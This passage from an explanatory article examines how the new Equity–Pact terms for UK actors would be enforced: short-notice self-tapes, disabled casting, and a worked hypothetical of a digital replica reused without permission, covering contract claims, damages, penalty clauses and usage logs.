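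The self-tape rules are also hard to enforce because they apply before an actor is hired. An actor who receives ten pages at 6pm and must send a recording the next morning has no contract to enforce. The casting director who sent the pages works for the producer and may never have signed anything with Equity. The notice rule can still work, because an agent can quote it and most casting directors will not want a dispute with the union over two days. But an actor who missed a part because of short notice would have no obvious claim.

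The commitment on disabled roles has the same gap, since the disabled actor the producer overlooked has no contract either. That actor might have a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, which also protects job applicants, but the claim would not depend on the Pact agreement.

### A replica reused without permission

Suppose an actor films a television series in spring 2027 on a contract that incorporates the new terms. The production company scans the actor to make a digital replica for a drowning scene, with permission to use it in that series only. In 2029 the same company puts the replica in the background of a hospital corridor in another series, without asking or paying the actor.

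The actor first has to find out that a replica has been used. Neither published account of the deal mentions a duty to report each use, so discovery may depend on a friend recognising the actor's face on screen, and perhaps nobody will in a dark corridor shot lasting two seconds. If someone does, the agent should save the episode and ask the company for an explanation. The actor can also make a data protection request for the files the company holds and an account of what it has done with them.

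The agent then needs to check the contract for a special stipulation allowing wider use, which would probably end the claim. The agent also needs to check which company the contract names, because if a different company made the second series, the actor has no contract with that company. The actor could still sue the first company for handing over the replica, but would need another basis for a claim against the second, such as data protection law or proof that it knowingly persuaded the first to break its promise.

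Most cases like this would probably end with a letter from Equity and a payment. The actor has the most leverage before broadcast, because distributors and insurers usually want evidence that a producer has cleared the rights in everything on screen. An unresolved complaint could delay a sale worth far more than the actor's fee. After broadcast, the company has less reason to settle quickly.

If the letter fails, the actor can go to court. In England and Wales, the actor has six years from the breach to bring a contract claim. Claims worth up to £10,000 usually go through the small claims procedure, where the winner normally cannot recover the cost of a lawyer. Equity could support the actor, but the contract and the claim belong to the actor. A judge could order the company to stop using the replica, though this is more likely before release than after the series has been sold around the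 world.

The court would also have to set damages, which are meant to put the actor where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the deal sets a fee for using a replica, the natural starting point is that fee. If it does not, the judge might estimate what the two sides would have agreed for permission. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court limited that method to cases where the broken promise protected something comparable to an asset. Control over a replica arguably qualifies, but the actor would have to persuade the court that it does.

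If the fee would have been £300, an actor who wins a claim gets roughly £300, even one who would have refused at any price, because English courts do not award punitive damages for breach of contract. The company therefore pays about what it would have paid if it had asked, plus the cost of the dispute.

This gives a careless or dishonest producer little reason to ask first. If only one performer in five finds out, using five replicas without permission costs £300 in damages, while paying all five performers would cost £1,500. Equity and Pact could write a larger fixed payment for unauthorised use into the standard contract. English law allows this as long as the sum is not out of all proportion to the performer's legitimate interest in being asked. In this example, the payment would have to be five times the normal fee to remove the saving, and a producer might challenge it as a penalty.

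A better remedy would make discovery more likely. Producers could keep a log of every use of a replica and show it to the performer on request. Effects companies already track which digital models appear in which shots, so the extra work should be modest. If performers discovered four in five unauthorised uses, a payment of only one and a quarter times the normal fee would remove the saving.
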